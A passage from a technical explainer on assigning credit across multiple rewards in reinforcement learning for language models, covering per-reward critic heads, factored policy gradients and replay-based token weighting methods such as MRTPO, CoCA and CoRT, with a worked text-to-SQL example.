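The wrong operator gets an advantage of −0.54, and every other part of the response gets a positive one. GDPO gave every token in the response 0.13. In the model with $K$ independent decisions, exact predictions of this kind would remove all the noise from the other decisions.

Real critics make errors, so PPO usually counts later changes as well:

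$$A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\lambda = 0$, the advantage includes only the token's own change. With $\lambda = 1$, the advantage is the final reward minus $V(s_t)$, so it depends less on the critic but includes the effects of everything after the token. In the example, the operator's advantage becomes −0.39, and the correctly chosen table and columns get −0.15 because of the mistake that follows them.

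### Why exact separate values change nothing

The critic in the example makes three predictions, but a critic that predicted only the total would have given the operator the same −0.54. This is true in general. If $R_k$ is the final score on reward $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight, then the expected value of the sum is the sum of the expected values:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k w_k R_k \,\Big|\, s\Big] = \sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{E}[R_k \mid s] = \sum_k w_k V_k(s)$$

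The advantage only adds and subtracts values, so it splits in the same way:

$$A_t = \sum_k w_k A_{t,k}$$

The result holds only if the critic evaluates the same policy for every reward, the weights stay fixed, and the total is a weighted sum, which rules out the soft minimum in RVPO. The rewards don't have to be independent. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) prove the same result for action values in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*. The critic of the driving system in *DriveZero* (2026) has one output per reward term, but the outputs add up to the total return and PPO still optimises a single combined reward.

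Separating the values can therefore affect training only if the separate predictions are more accurate, if the developer changes how the rewards combine, or if the procedure leaves out rewards that a token can't affect.

Changing the combination is the simplest of these. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that a developer can change the weights without retraining the critic, because the weights aren't part of what each output predicts. They changed the weights to phase in a reward that was discouraging exploration. A critic trained on the total would be wrong as soon as the weights changed.

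Standardising each reward's advantages separately also changes the rewards' weights, as in GDPO. *Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking* (2025) does this for a robot with an arm and legs. It uses separate critics for walking, handling objects and the timing of footsteps, and adds their standardised advantages.

*Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2025) divides all the advantages by the same number to preserve their relative sizes, then computes a separate gradient for each reward. If the gradient of a secondary reward, such as a penalty for using too much force, points partly against the gradient of the main task, the method removes the opposing part. For example, if the task's gradient is (1, 0) and the penalty's is (−0.5, 1), the penalty's becomes (0, 1), and the combined update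 changes from (0.5, 1) to (1, 1). Across 13 simulated robot tasks, the method improved on PPO by 4.6% on average, and by more where the rewards conflicted more. However, the policy no longer maximises the original sum of rewards, because the penalty loses influence where it conflicts with the task.

### Values that assume the wrong future

The idea of separate values comes from work on agents that estimate the value $Q(s,a)$ of each possible action $a$ in a state $s$. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) built an agent from sub-agents that each learn from their own reward. The sub-agents pass their estimates to an arbitrator, which takes the action whose estimates have the highest sum.

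Whether this works depends on how the sub-agents' value estimates account for later actions. Q-learning computes each sub-agent's estimates as if the next action will be the best one for that sub-agent's own reward. Sarsa, another standard algorithm, uses the next action that the arbitrator takes. Russell and Zimdars showed that Sarsa leads to the best overall policy and that separate Q-learning does not.

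To see why, suppose there are two rewards and the agent can either accept 0.75 of each, for a total of 1.5, or walk to a fork. At the fork, turning left earns 1 of the first reward and turning right earns 1 of the second. Under Q-learning, each sub-agent values the fork at 1, because it calculates the value as if the agent will turn toward that sub-agent's reward. The arbitrator adds the two values to get 2 and chooses the fork, but the agent earns only 1. Under Sarsa, the two values of the fork add up to 1, since the agent can turn only one way, and the arbitrator chooses the 1.5.

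In *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) replaced the sub-agents with a single neural network that has one output, or head, for each reward. They knew about the problem with Q-learning and aimed for values that were easy to learn and led to good but not necessarily optimal behaviour. In a test where an agent collects fruit on a grid, the Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA) worked best when each head estimated the value of moving at random. The heads then all evaluate the same policy, so their sum is exact, although the policy is a poor one.

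A later method, RD2, keeps the separate heads but evaluates all of them at the next action with the highest total value across heads, according to *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021). A PPO critic also avoids the problem, because every head predicts future reward under the current policy.

### When separate values are easier to learn

HRA's best-known result is on the video game Ms. Pac-Man, where it averaged 25,304 points from the usual starting position. The best earlier result for a learning system was 6,673, and the human baseline was 15,693. Van Seijen and colleagues gave every pellet, ghost and fruit its own reward. The value of one pellet depends mainly on where the player and the pellet are, so each estimate had to cover about a thousand situations, compared with about $10^{77}$ for the whole game.

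This is weak evidence for separate values alone, because van Seijen and colleagues also gave the system the positions of the objects, a large penalty for touching a ghost and special heads for exploration. The object positions alone didn't explain the result, as a standard method that received them scored only 2,423.

In the text-to-SQL example, this kind of simplification would help with some rewards more than others. A head for format can rely mainly on the tags, but the prediction of a head for the right result still depends on the whole query. Separate heads also get more informative training data. Rollouts B and C both have a total reward of 2, so a critic trained only on totals gets the same target for a wrong operator as for missing tags, while separate heads get targets that distinguish the two faults.

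Sometimes only the total reward is available. *RD2* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2020) tried to recover the separate rewards in a small game where finding treasure earns 2 points and hitting a monster costs 2. A total of 0 can mean that both things happened or that neither did. The paper trained a network to split the total into two parts, each depending on as few features of the game as possible and on different features from the other. When both events happened, the network predicted 1.92 and −1.84, and when neither did, it predicted 0.11 and −0.15. This worked because the treasure and the monster had separate coordinates, unlike the parts of a sentence.

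Learning several values can also be harder than learning one. MacGlashan and colleagues added separate heads to soft actor-critic, a standard method for continuous control, and tested it on eight tasks. With only this change, it did much worse than the original. Soft actor-critic trains two value networks and uses the lower estimate to avoid overestimating, and one cause of the drop was doing this separately for each reward. If one network predicts 3 and 1 for two rewards and the other predicts 1 and 3, both totals are 4, but the lower estimates add up to only 2. Using both estimates from the network with the lower total fixed this. Once they also adjusted for conflicts between the heads' gradients, the method slightly outperformed the original overall.

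### Leaving out rewards that an action cannot affect

Spooner, Vadori and Ganesh (2021), in *Factored Policy Gradients*, start from a graph that links each part of an action to the rewards it can affect. When updating one part, they use only the rewards linked to it. If $K_{ij}$ is 1 when part $i$ affects reward $j$ and 0 otherwise, the update for part $i$ is

$$g_i = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_i(a_i \mid s)\,\sum_j K_{ij}\, w_j\, R_j.$$

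If the graph is correct and the policy chooses the parts independently, this doesn't change the average update, because a reward that part $i$ cannot affect acts like a baseline.

The variance of the update falls by

$$\alpha_i\,\mathbb{E}[b_i^2] + 2\beta_i\,\mathbb{E}[b_i],$$

where $b_i$ is the weighted sum of the omitted rewards, $\alpha_i$ is the average squared size of the gradient, and $\beta_i$ depends on the rewards that remain. The first term is never negative, but the second can be. If the remaining rewards are usually near 10 and the omitted ones near −10, for example, they had been cancelling out, and dropping one group makes the update noisier. Spooner and colleagues show that if every reward has a lower limit, adding suitable constants prevents this. Subtracting each reward's average also removes the second term. In the model with $K$ decisions, the omitted rewards are the entire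 source of the noise. If every part of the action affects every reward, there is nothing to omit and no gain.

An incorrect graph biases the update, but the bias can be worth accepting. Spooner and colleagues trained a policy to control nine traffic lights and, for each light, ignored delays on streets that didn't connect to it directly. Traffic flows from one junction to the next, so this graph was incorrect, but the policy still learned faster and ended up performing better than one trained on the total delay. On a grid of 12 junctions, performance got steadily worse as they included delays from further away.

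*Revisiting Action Factorization for Complex Action Spaces* (2026) reports a similar benefit on a small test task with several simultaneous actions. PPO scored about 80 when each action had its own advantage and about 15 with a single shared value. With the shared value, rewards of ±1 for the active action masked a signal of −0.1 for the inactive one.

Text rarely satisfies the condition, because each token the policy generates depends on all the earlier ones. A closing tag written after a finished query can affect only the format reward, so it is safe to leave out the other two. But an opening tag comes before the query and could change what the policy writes in it. Suppose starting with a plan raises the chance of a right result from 0.45 to 0.60. If the graph links the planning tokens only to format, they get no credit for that 0.15 gain, and more rollouts wouldn't correct the error.

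Separate value heads don't need such a graph. If a token has no effect on a reward, an exact head's prediction doesn't change at that token, just as the format and execution predictions don't change at B's operator. With $\lambda = 0$, the reward then contributes nothing to the token's advantage. But the same is true of an exact critic for the total. A known graph is useful when the critic is inaccurate, or when $\lambda$ is close to 1 and later luck on an unrelated reward enters the advantage.

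### Separate heads in language and image models

*Reward-Wise Value Estimation for Multi-Reward Optimization in Large Language Models* (ICML 2026) trains language models using PPO with one critic network that has a separate head for each reward. This takes less computation than training a whole critic for each reward. The paper reports consistent improvements in the policy and the critic on mathematics and multi-turn search tasks. It also proves that the multi-head loss has a lower irreducible error than the single-head loss. Irreducible error is the error that remains even with perfect predictions, because the outcome is still uncertain.

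A lower irreducible error doesn't necessarily mean a better estimate of the total. At the start of rollout B, the execution and result rewards have probabilities of 0.75 and 0.45. Their variances are 0.19 and 0.25, so two perfect heads have a combined squared error of 0.44. A perfect single head has an error of 0.66, because the two rewards tend to be earned or missed together, which makes their sum vary more. If exactly one of two equally likely rewards were always earned, two heads would have an error of 0.50 and a single head would have none. In both cases, adding up the perfect separate predictions gives the same estimate of the total as the single head, so any improvement in training must come from how well real heads learn.

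A more direct test comes from image generation. A diffusion model produces an image by removing noise in many steps, and it usually receives rewards only for the finished image. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, trained such a model with PPO on three equally weighted rewards. CLIP measures how well the image matches the prompt, HPSv2.1 predicts human preference, and GenEval checks whether the requested objects are present and correctly arranged. They compared a critic with a separate head for each reward to one with a single head for all three.

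| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | CLIP | HPSv2.1 | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.225 | 0.173 | 0.156 |
| GRPO | 0.281 | 0.347 | 0.469 |
| PPO, one shared head | 0.280 | 0.314 | 0.424 |
| PPO, separate heads | 0.290 | 0.344 | 0.499 |

Separate heads did better on all three rewards. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the rewards' different scales and to less interference between them. Their explanation fits the linearity argument, since the two critics should differ only in how well they learn. The table gives one figure per method and doesn't show how much results vary between runs.

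The results against GRPO are less clear. The critic with separate heads beat GRPO on two of the three rewards, and the one with a shared head beat it on none. On a larger model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the critic with separate heads scored 0.924 on GenEval, compared with 0.771 for GRPO, but scored lower than GRPO on CLIP and HPSv2.1.

A comparison from robotics is harder to interpret. In *Critic Architecture Matters*, Yardımcı (2026) trained a humanoid robot to walk and reach for objects. The robot completed 65.2% of its reaches with separate critics and 53.8% with a single critic. But the test kept the robot's fingers open, whereas the single-critic policy had learned to control them, and Yardımcı says a test that changes only the critic is still needed.

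### What a critic costs

Adding heads to an existing critic takes little extra compute or memory. If the network represents each position by 4,096 numbers, another linear head adds 4,097 weights to a model with billions. The critic itself takes up most of the compute and memory. *T1* (2026), which trains agents to work in a computer terminal, uses a second full-size copy of the model as its critic. For one of its main runs, it first trained that critic for a full pass over a set of tasks.

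A critic can be smaller than the policy, but it can also be less accurate. *VETTA* (2026) removes some of the critic's layers and adds separate heads for turns and tokens. *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) found that a single small critic did worse than one as large as the policy. Several small critics, each trained on different prompts, outperformed ordinary PPO by more than 6% on Qwen3-4B-Base and about 3% on two larger models.

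How long the critic trains before the first policy update also affects the result. In a test with GenEval as the only reward, Liang and colleagues raised the final score from 0.54 to 0.64 by first training the critic alone for 15 iterations. With 100 iterations, the score was only 0.59. The choice of $\lambda$ matters too. At $\lambda = 0.95$, a change in the prediction 100 tokens later gets only 0.6% of its full weight, so early tokens get almost no information from a reward at the end. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) lists this among the known weaknesses of PPO for language models, but concludes that improved critics bring clear benefits on long reasoning tasks.

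In return, a critic needs only one rollout per prompt, while GRPO needs a group. Liang and colleagues generated the same number of images with both methods, so PPO could train on more prompts. A critic can also learn from a reward that is inactive in a group. If the critic predicts a 5% chance of success and all four rollouts fail, each gets an advantage of −0.05 with $\lambda = 1$, whereas GRPO would give each an advantage of zero.

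For a developer who already uses PPO, separate value heads require little extra compute, and some evidence supports using them. The case for adopting a critic just to separate the rewards is much weaker, especially for short responses, where generating a group of rollouts takes little compute and the extra precision may not justify a second large model.

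## Giving each reward to the tokens that earned it

A critic has to learn by trial and error which tokens change the expected reward. It has less to learn if the person or program that scores a response also marks the part that earned or lost the reward.

### Rewards that come with a location

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu et al., 2023) was an early demonstration of this, using paragraph-length answers to factual questions. Human annotators marked irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, false or unverifiable statements, and answers that left out information. They seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but agreed reasonably well on whether a clause was irrelevant or a sentence false. Wu and colleagues therefore trained one reward model to judge the relevance of each clause, another to judge the facts in each sentence,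 and a third to judge the completeness of the whole answer.

Each score arrives at the last token of the text it concerns. If $R_k(j)$ is the score of reward model $k$ for its $j$th segment, and $T_{k,j}$ is the position of that segment's last token, the reward at token $t$ is

$$r_t = \sum_k \sum_j w_k\,R_k(j)\;\mathbb 1[t = T_{k,j}],$$

minus a small penalty for drifting away from the original model. PPO then computes the advantages. If the second sentence of an answer is false, the penalty no longer affects the third sentence, which comes after it. It can still affect the first sentence, because PPO passes part of each later reward back to earlier tokens.

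The clearest evidence comes from a second task with a single criterion, in which GPT-2 learned to continue web text without toxic language. In one version, a toxicity detector scored the finished text. In the other, each sentence received a reward equal to how much it lowered the toxicity score. Apart from a constant, the sentence rewards add up to the reward for the whole text, so both versions had the same goal and differed only in where the reward arrived. Wu and colleagues sampled four continuations per prompt, took the highest toxicity score for each prompt, and averaged these scores over all prompts. The average was 0.192 before training, 0.130 with one reward at the end and 0.081 with a reward for each sentence. The text was also more fluent with sentence rewards.

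On factual questions, annotators preferred the answers of the model trained on located errors in 30.5% of cases and those of a model trained on overall preferences in 24.5%. Some of this gain may come from more accurate rewards rather than from their placement, because the reward model for overall preferences agreed with annotators in only 57.2% of comparisons, while the one for completeness was right in 70.9% of its comparisons. Marking errors took annotators about six minutes per question, the same as comparing answers.

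### Finding the tokens that a verifier depends on

Most verifiers don't show which part of a response is at fault. Running a database query can show that it returns the wrong rows, but not that the error is in the operator. In *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the policy itself to try to find the relevant tokens. Their method, Multi-Reward-to-Token Policy Optimization (MRTPO), computes a separate advantage for each reward, as GDPO does, and then spreads each advantage unevenly over the response.

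MRTPO uses the information that each verifier relies on, such as a reference query. If showing the policy this information changes what it would have written at some point in its response, MRTPO treats that point as relevant to that verifier's reward.

MRTPO first writes the information as text. For text-to-SQL, one block of text states the required format, another gives the database's error message if the query failed, and a third gives the reference query. For each reward, MRTPO then builds one prompt with the original question and all the blocks, and another that leaves out only that reward's block. It doesn't use the simpler comparison between the question alone and the question plus one block, because the added length alone might change the predictions. In instruction following, the constraints are already in the prompt, so MRTPO removes one constraint at a time.

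Next, the policy rereads its finished response after each prompt and computes the probabilities of the next token at every position. It generates no new text, so each replay takes only one pass through the network. Let $p$ be the probabilities at one position with all the blocks, $p'$ those without the block for reward $k$, and $m$ the average of the two. The relevance of token $t$ to reward $k$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance between $p$ and $p'$:

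$$q_{k,t} = \sqrt{\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,m) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p'\,\|\,m)}{2\ln 2}}$$

This distance is 0 if the block makes no difference and 1 if the two sets of probabilities don't overlap. Suppose the policy gives `>=` a probability of 0.40 and `>` a probability of 0.60 without the reference query, and 0.02 and 0.98 with it. The distance is then 0.43. The distance is close to 0 at a keyword that the policy was almost certain to write in either case. The operator's relevance would be the same if the policy had sampled `>`, because the formula compares only the probabilities. The reward determines whether the token gains or loses probability.

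MRTPO turns these distances into weights by comparing each token with the response's average relevance $\bar q_k$:

$$w_{k,t} = (1-\beta) + \beta\,\frac{q_{k,t}}{\bar q_k}$$

Zhai and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5, so half of each advantage is spread evenly across the tokens and the other half is divided according to their relevance. A token of average relevance gets a weight of 1, and no token gets less than 0.5. The weights average 1 over the response, so the average advantage per token is the same as under GDPO.

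Finally, MRTPO adds up the weighted advantages at each token and divides by their standard deviation over the batch:

$$S_t = \sum_k A_k\,w_{k,t}, \qquad \hat A_t = \frac{S_t}{\mathrm{std}_{\text{batch}}(S)}$$

To limit the effect, MRTPO raises $\beta$ gradually from 0 over the first ten training steps. If the root mean square over the batch of the changes to the token advantages exceeds that of the uniform advantages, MRTPO also shrinks all the changes by the same factor.

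### The two tied rollouts

In the text-to-SQL example, rollout B has the wrong operator and rollout C lacks the required tags. B's advantages are 0.50 for format, 0.50 for running and −0.87 for the result, and C's are −1.50, 0.50 and 0.87. GDPO sums each rollout's advantages, so every token in B gets 0.13 and every token in C gets −0.13.

Suppose B has four tokens for the tags and 16 for the query, while C has 16 query tokens and no tags. The weights below are invented for illustration. In B, the tags have three times the average relevance to the format reward, and the operator has eight times the average relevance to the result reward. MRTPO would therefore give the operator a weight of $0.5 + 0.5 \times 8 = 4.5$ for the result, which turns the penalty of −0.87 into −3.90.

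C has no tags to penalise. Zhai and colleagues found that when a response lacks required text, relevance tends to shift to where the text should have been, such as the opening token if quotation marks are missing. The example therefore gives C's first token a weight of 4 for format, and C's operator a weight of 4 for the result.

| Part of the response | Tokens | Format | Query executes | Right result | Total |
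|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: tags | 4 | 1.00 | 0.25 | −0.43 | 0.82 |
| B: operator `>=` | 1 | 0.38 | 0.56 | −3.90 | −2.96 |
| B: rest of the query | 15 | 0.38 | 0.56 | −0.78 | 0.16 |
| C: first token, where a tag should be | 1 | −6.00 | 0.50 | 0.69 | −4.81 |
| C: operator `>` | 1 | −1.20 | 0.50 | 3.46 | 2.76 |
| C: rest of the query | 14 | −1.20 | 0.50 | 0.69 | −0.01 |

Before the batch step, these totals still average 0.13 over B and −0.13 over C, but the penalty in B now falls on the operator and the penalty in C falls where the tags should be. With the simplified update used earlier (a step size of 0.5 on the two raw scores), GDPO would raise the probability of B's wrong operator from 0.40 to 0.42, while MRTPO would lower it to 0.10. GDPO would lower the probability of C's correct operator from 0.60 to 0.59, while MRTPO would raise it to 0.82.

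The rest of C's query is correct but gets an advantage of about zero, because every token keeps at least half of the format penalty, and this cancels the credit for the right result.

Real replays are less sharply focused than this. In text-to-SQL, Zhai and colleagues found that the tags had about twice the average relevance to the format reward, and the selected columns about twice the average relevance to the result. But when the three advantages nearly cancel, as they do for B, a small shift in relevance is enough to make the operator's total negative. Its total would be negative if its relevance to the result were above about 1.2 times the average, and at twice the average it would be −0.36.

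### What the placement adds

Zhai and colleagues tested MRTPO on three tasks where programs checked every reward. The table gives average accuracy across several benchmarks for the two tasks with the largest gains.

| Task and model | Rewards per prompt | GRPO | GDPO | MRTPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-SQL, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 3 | 65.37% | 67.32% | 68.60% |
| Text-to-SQL, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 3 | 70.93% | 71.55% | 73.15% |
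| Instruction following, Qwen3-4B | 5 to 13 | 61.12% | 61.37% | 62.54% |
| Instruction following, Qwen2.5-7B | 5 to 13 | 56.54% | 56.67% | 57.36% |

The result for the larger text-to-SQL model is the most convincing. MRTPO leads GDPO by 1.6 points, and the standard deviation across training runs is at most 0.3 points for either method. For the smaller model, MRTPO's lead of 1.3 points is less than GDPO's standard deviation of 1.7.

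In tool calling, which has two rewards, MRTPO scored 0.1 to 1.6 points higher than GDPO across two models and both parts of the benchmark. Zhai and colleagues conclude that the benefit grows with the number of rewards, as the model with $K$ independent decisions predicts. They cite IFBench, an instruction-following benchmark whose constraints did not occur in training, where MRTPO raised the share of prompts with every constraint satisfied by 2.4 points on one model and 3.2 on the other. But averaged over all the instruction-following benchmarks, the gains were only 1.2 and 0.7 points, smaller than in text-to-SQL, which has three rewards. On one benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B scored 1.8 points lower with MRTPO. The tasks also differ in much more than the number of rewards, so the prediction still needs a test that varies only that number.

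MRTPO's effect on learning speed is easier to see. After ten steps of tool-calling training, the smaller model produced the required format in 97% of test cases with MRTPO, compared with 2% for GDPO and 4% for GRPO. The gap is so large because format scores rise steeply once they start to improve. During training, the median format reward reached 0.8 at step 13 with MRTPO, only six steps earlier than with GDPO. DARA, which only changes each reward's weight, was almost as fast in Zheng and colleagues' experiments. When a reward is slow to start rising, increasing its weight may therefore help about as much as assigning it to the right tokens.

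The lead lasted on longer tasks. The larger text-to-SQL model passed GDPO's final accuracy at step 60 of 100. The smaller model's responses became 40% shorter than under GDPO, which Zhai and colleagues attribute to weaker reinforcement of reasoning that doesn't affect the query.

Two further experiments with the larger text-to-SQL model changed only the placement.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
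| GDPO | 71.55% |
| MRTPO with each response's weights shuffled | 71.03% |
| One replay for all rewards together | 72.56% |
| MRTPO | 73.15% |

Shuffling the weights among the tokens removes the whole 1.6-point gain. A joint replay, which uses the same token weights for every reward, recovers 1.0 point of it. So most of the benefit on this task comes from finding the parts of a response that matter to any reward, and about a third comes from separating the rewards.

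Training steps took 10% to 20% longer with MRTPO than with GDPO. The slowdown was this small because MRTPO skips the replay when a reward is inactive in a group, so it replayed only 12% to 21% of response-reward pairs. The slowdown would be larger for a task in which most rewards stay active. MRTPO also can't assign a reward such as length to particular tokens, because no single token makes a response too long, so every token in the response gets the same advantage for that reward. Zhai and colleagues used models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, so we don't know whether larger models would show the same gains.

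### Criteria that a language model judges

For many tasks, no program can check the answer, so developers often write a rubric (a list of criteria) and ask a language model to judge whether a response meets each one. *CoCA* (Zhu, Ma et al., 2026) uses a similar replay for medical and scientific questions. It adds one criterion at a time to the prompt and measures how much the policy's predictions change. To limit computation, it does this only for the two criteria that contribute most to a response's advantage.

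CoCA calculates a response's credit for a criterion by multiplying the criterion's weight by the difference between the response's score and the group average, without standardising the rewards as MRTPO does. In the text-to-SQL group, this would give response B credits of 0.25, 0.25 and −0.50, and response C credits of −0.75, 0.25 and 0.50, up to a common factor. Both sets add up to zero, so the two responses remain tied, as they should if the developer values all three rewards equally. The wrong operator can still lose probability, and the correct one can gain it. Olaleye and colleagues object that GDPO separates tied responses by changing the developer's weights. Placing each reward separately answers this objection because the method no longer needs to break the tie.

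Such cancellation is common. In about half of the responses Zhu and colleagues examined, at least one criterion's credit had the opposite sign from the response's overall advantage. Qwen3-8B averaged 64.5% over seven benchmarks after training with CoCA, compared with 60.3% after training with a uniform advantage and 55.3% before training. Compared with the uniform-advantage model, the CoCA model also met more of the criteria that the original model had failed (46.3% against 36.7% on medical questions) and failed fewer of those the original had met (8.6% against 10.8%).

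Using the same weights for all criteria gave 61.7%, so most of the gain came from treating the criteria separately. This is the reverse of the text-to-SQL result, possibly because the three text-to-SQL rewards overlap (a query must run before it can be right), while rubric criteria often concern different statements in an answer. Shuffling the weights lowered the average to 53.1%, below the untrained model, so misplaced weights can evidently do much more harm than a uniform advantage.

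### Learning relevance, or replaying once

*Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) trains a separate model, called a discriminator, to recognise which tokens matter to each constraint. A strong language model first marks the passages that satisfy or violate each constraint in a set of example responses. For some of these examples, a model has taken a good response and changed as little as possible to break a constraint, so the discriminator learns to find small differences. For a new response, the discriminator estimates the probability $p_{k,t}$ that token $t$ matters to constraint $k$. The method gives the token a reward of $+p_{k,t}$ if the response satisfies the constraint and $-p_{k,t}$ if it doesn't, and standardises these rewards within the response. It then averages over the constraints and adds half of the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage.

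This raised the share of prompts with every constraint satisfied by an average of 2.5 points over the strongest methods that use one advantage per response. The discriminator added 8.5% to the GPU time of training, not counting the time needed to train the discriminator itself. With random token weights, Qwen3-4B's score on IFEval, a standard instruction-following test, fell from 83.0% to 70.4%, although its score on IFBench stayed the same.

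The standardisation also penalises tokens that had nothing to do with a success. If one token out of 20 is relevant to a satisfied constraint, that token gets 4.36 and the other 19 get −0.23 each. Those 19 tokens lose some probability unless the rest of the advantage offsets this. In MRTPO, a reward that a response earned never counts against any of its tokens.

Missing text is also a problem for the discriminator. One constraint required responses to start with "My Answer:". When a response started with "Answer:" instead, the discriminator assigned almost no relevance to any token, so it could not place the penalty. A replay has an advantage here because removing the constraint would change the policy's prediction for the first token, even though the required word never appears.

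*CoRT* (2026) uses the policy to recompute the probability of each token in its response after a prompt without any of the criteria. It uses the differences from the original probabilities to redistribute the single GRPO advantage over the response. This takes one replay in total, rather than one for each reward, and doesn't require a discriminator. The paper reports an average gain of 4.4 points over GRPO.

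CoRT starts from one advantage, so all the tokens in a response move in the same direction. If rollout B has a small positive advantage, as it does under GDPO, giving the operator more weight reinforces the mistake more strongly than a uniform advantage would. If B's advantage is zero, CoRT has nothing to redistribute. Two other groups, both comparing CoRT with their own methods, found smaller gains than the CoRT paper reports. Its average was 0.2 to 0.3 points below GRPO's in instruction-following tests by Zhai and colleagues, and 0.4 points above the uniform method's in tests by Zhu and colleagues.

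### Relevance and cause

A replay shows where a verifier's information would have changed the policy's predictions, which is different from showing which token caused the reward. Suppose the reference query contains `quantity > 10`, and the policy wrote the equivalent `10 < quantity`. With the reference in its prompt, the policy would probably have started with `quantity`, so the replay would show a large shift at a choice that didn't affect the result.

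In tool calling, by contrast, Zhai and colleagues found that relevance to the correctness reward fell mostly on the reasoning before the call, while function names and punctuation got about a fifth of their share. This is reasonable if the reasoning had already determined which function to call. But if the reference lets the policy correct itself late, the replay will identify where the policy could still have recovered, not the earlier sentence that caused the error.

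He, Wu and Wang (2026) give the strongest reason for doubt in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit*. They had models reread 400 solutions to maths problems, once with a note that the solution was correct and excellent and once with a note that it was wrong and terrible. Most tokens hardly changed in probability. Of those that changed clearly under both notes, 91% to 96% changed in the same direction both times. The largest changes were at words such as "Wait", "Therefore" and "But", while numbers and mathematical operators hardly changed. The pattern was the same when the notes instead contained correct and incorrect reference solutions.

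He, Wu and Wang then did the opposite of MRTPO and reduced the credit of the most sensitive tokens by up to 20%. On five maths benchmarks, this worked better than GRPO with both models they tested. On the 2025 AIME, Qwen3-1.7B scored 43.6%, compared with 36.7% under GRPO. But mildly increasing the credit of the same tokens also improved on GRPO, and stronger changes in either direction helped little or made training collapse. The experiment therefore doesn't show that sensitive tokens deserve less credit in general.

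MRTPO and CoCA take the direction from the reward and only the location from the replay, so the finding about connecting words affects them but the finding about direction doesn't. Replays with rubrics can have the same weakness. *CriPO* (2026) reports that its replay picked out facts, numbers and formatting, but also grammatical function words that probably deserve little attention. MRTPO may have less of this problem because both of its prompts contain nearly the same additional text, while He, Wu and Wang compared a prompt with a note to one without. A reference query also contains specific tokens that the policy can compare with its own, whereas long mathematical reasoning can reach the same answer in many ways.

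A method can work without identifying causes exactly. If the weight at a position depends only on the text $s$ before it, the average update for one reward is

$$\mathbb E_a\big[w(s)\,A_k\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big] = w(s)\;\mathbb E_a\big[A_k\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big].$$

If the weight at a position does not depend on which token the policy sampled there, it changes how fast the policy learns at that position but not which token it learns to prefer. A wrong weight then wastes training but does not change that preference. MRTPO nearly meets this condition because its distance does not depend on the sampled token, although the average relevance and any error message depend on the whole response. With several rewards, misplaced weights can still change the balance between them. A planning sentence that affects the result but seems relevant only to format would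 be trained mainly for format, though it would keep at least half of its result advantage.

CoRT's weights depend on the sampled token, so the weight can't be moved outside the average. Suppose a response is already bound to fail with an advantage of −1, and the policy chooses between two equally good words with equal probability. If one has a weight of 1.5 and the other 0.5, the average update to the first word's score is

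$$\tfrac12(1.5)(-1)(0.5) + \tfrac12(0.5)(-1)(-0.5) = -0.25.$$

The policy learns to avoid the first word for no reason. The two terms cancel when their weights are equal. This may help explain why CoCA's average fell from 64.5% to 54.2% when Zhu and colleagues replaced their distance measure with the change in the sampled token's log-probability.

Evidence about where the replay distance is high can't establish which tokens earned the reward. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra mark the words that addressed a given criterion in 1,000 pairs of criteria and responses. In 98.8% of the pairs, the replay distance was higher on average at the marked words than elsewhere. The replay therefore locates text on the right subject, but a sentence can address a criterion without deciding whether the response meets it. The shuffling experiments show that the positions matter to training, but that could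 be true even if the replay only located relevant text.

Testing whether particular tokens caused a reward requires changing the text. Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Credit*, come closer to such a test by hiding parts of the model's reasoning and measuring how much the probability of the answer drops. Their measure still relies on the model's own predictions, and a gap in the reasoning may itself lower that probability, even if the missing words contributed nothing to the answer.

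When the verifiers are programs, we can test a token's effect more directly by changing it and scoring the response again. In rollout B, replacing `>=` with `>` raises the result score from 0 to 1 and leaves the other two scores the same, so the operator caused the loss of only that reward. Repeating this for tokens with high and low replay distances would show how well relevance predicts cause. For a token early in the reasoning, the policy would also have to rewrite the rest of the response, which depends on that token. It would write several new continuations with and without the change, and the difference in average reward would measure the token's effect.

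## Comparing rollouts that pass through the same point

We learn less about a token's effect by comparing two complete rollouts than by comparing continuations that share the text before that token. Complete rollouts usually differ in many places, and any of these differences could explain a gap in reward. *EPIG-Tree* (2026) points out that many of them are trivial, such as formatting, so sampling more complete rollouts adds less information than we might expect.

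Suppose two rollouts in the model with 13 independent decisions differ at decision 12, which is worth one point. If the other 12 decisions are random in both rollouts, they add noise with a standard deviation of 2.4 points to the difference in reward. If the rollouts share their first 11 decisions, only decision 13 is still random and the standard deviation falls to 0.7, so we need only a twelfth as many pairs for the same precision. A shared start doesn't help at decision 1, because there are no earlier decisions to share, and we still have to average over the 12 decisions that follow.

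### One choice, sixteen continuations

Suppose the policy is writing the query for customers with more than ten orders and has reached the comparison operator. We keep this text fixed, add `>` and let the policy finish the response eight times. Then we do the same with `>=`. Six of the eight continuations return the right result after `>`, but only one does after `>=`. (That one compares with 11 instead of 10, which selects the same customers.) The estimated difference is

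$$\frac{6}{8} - \frac{1}{8} = 0.625,$$

and its standard error is

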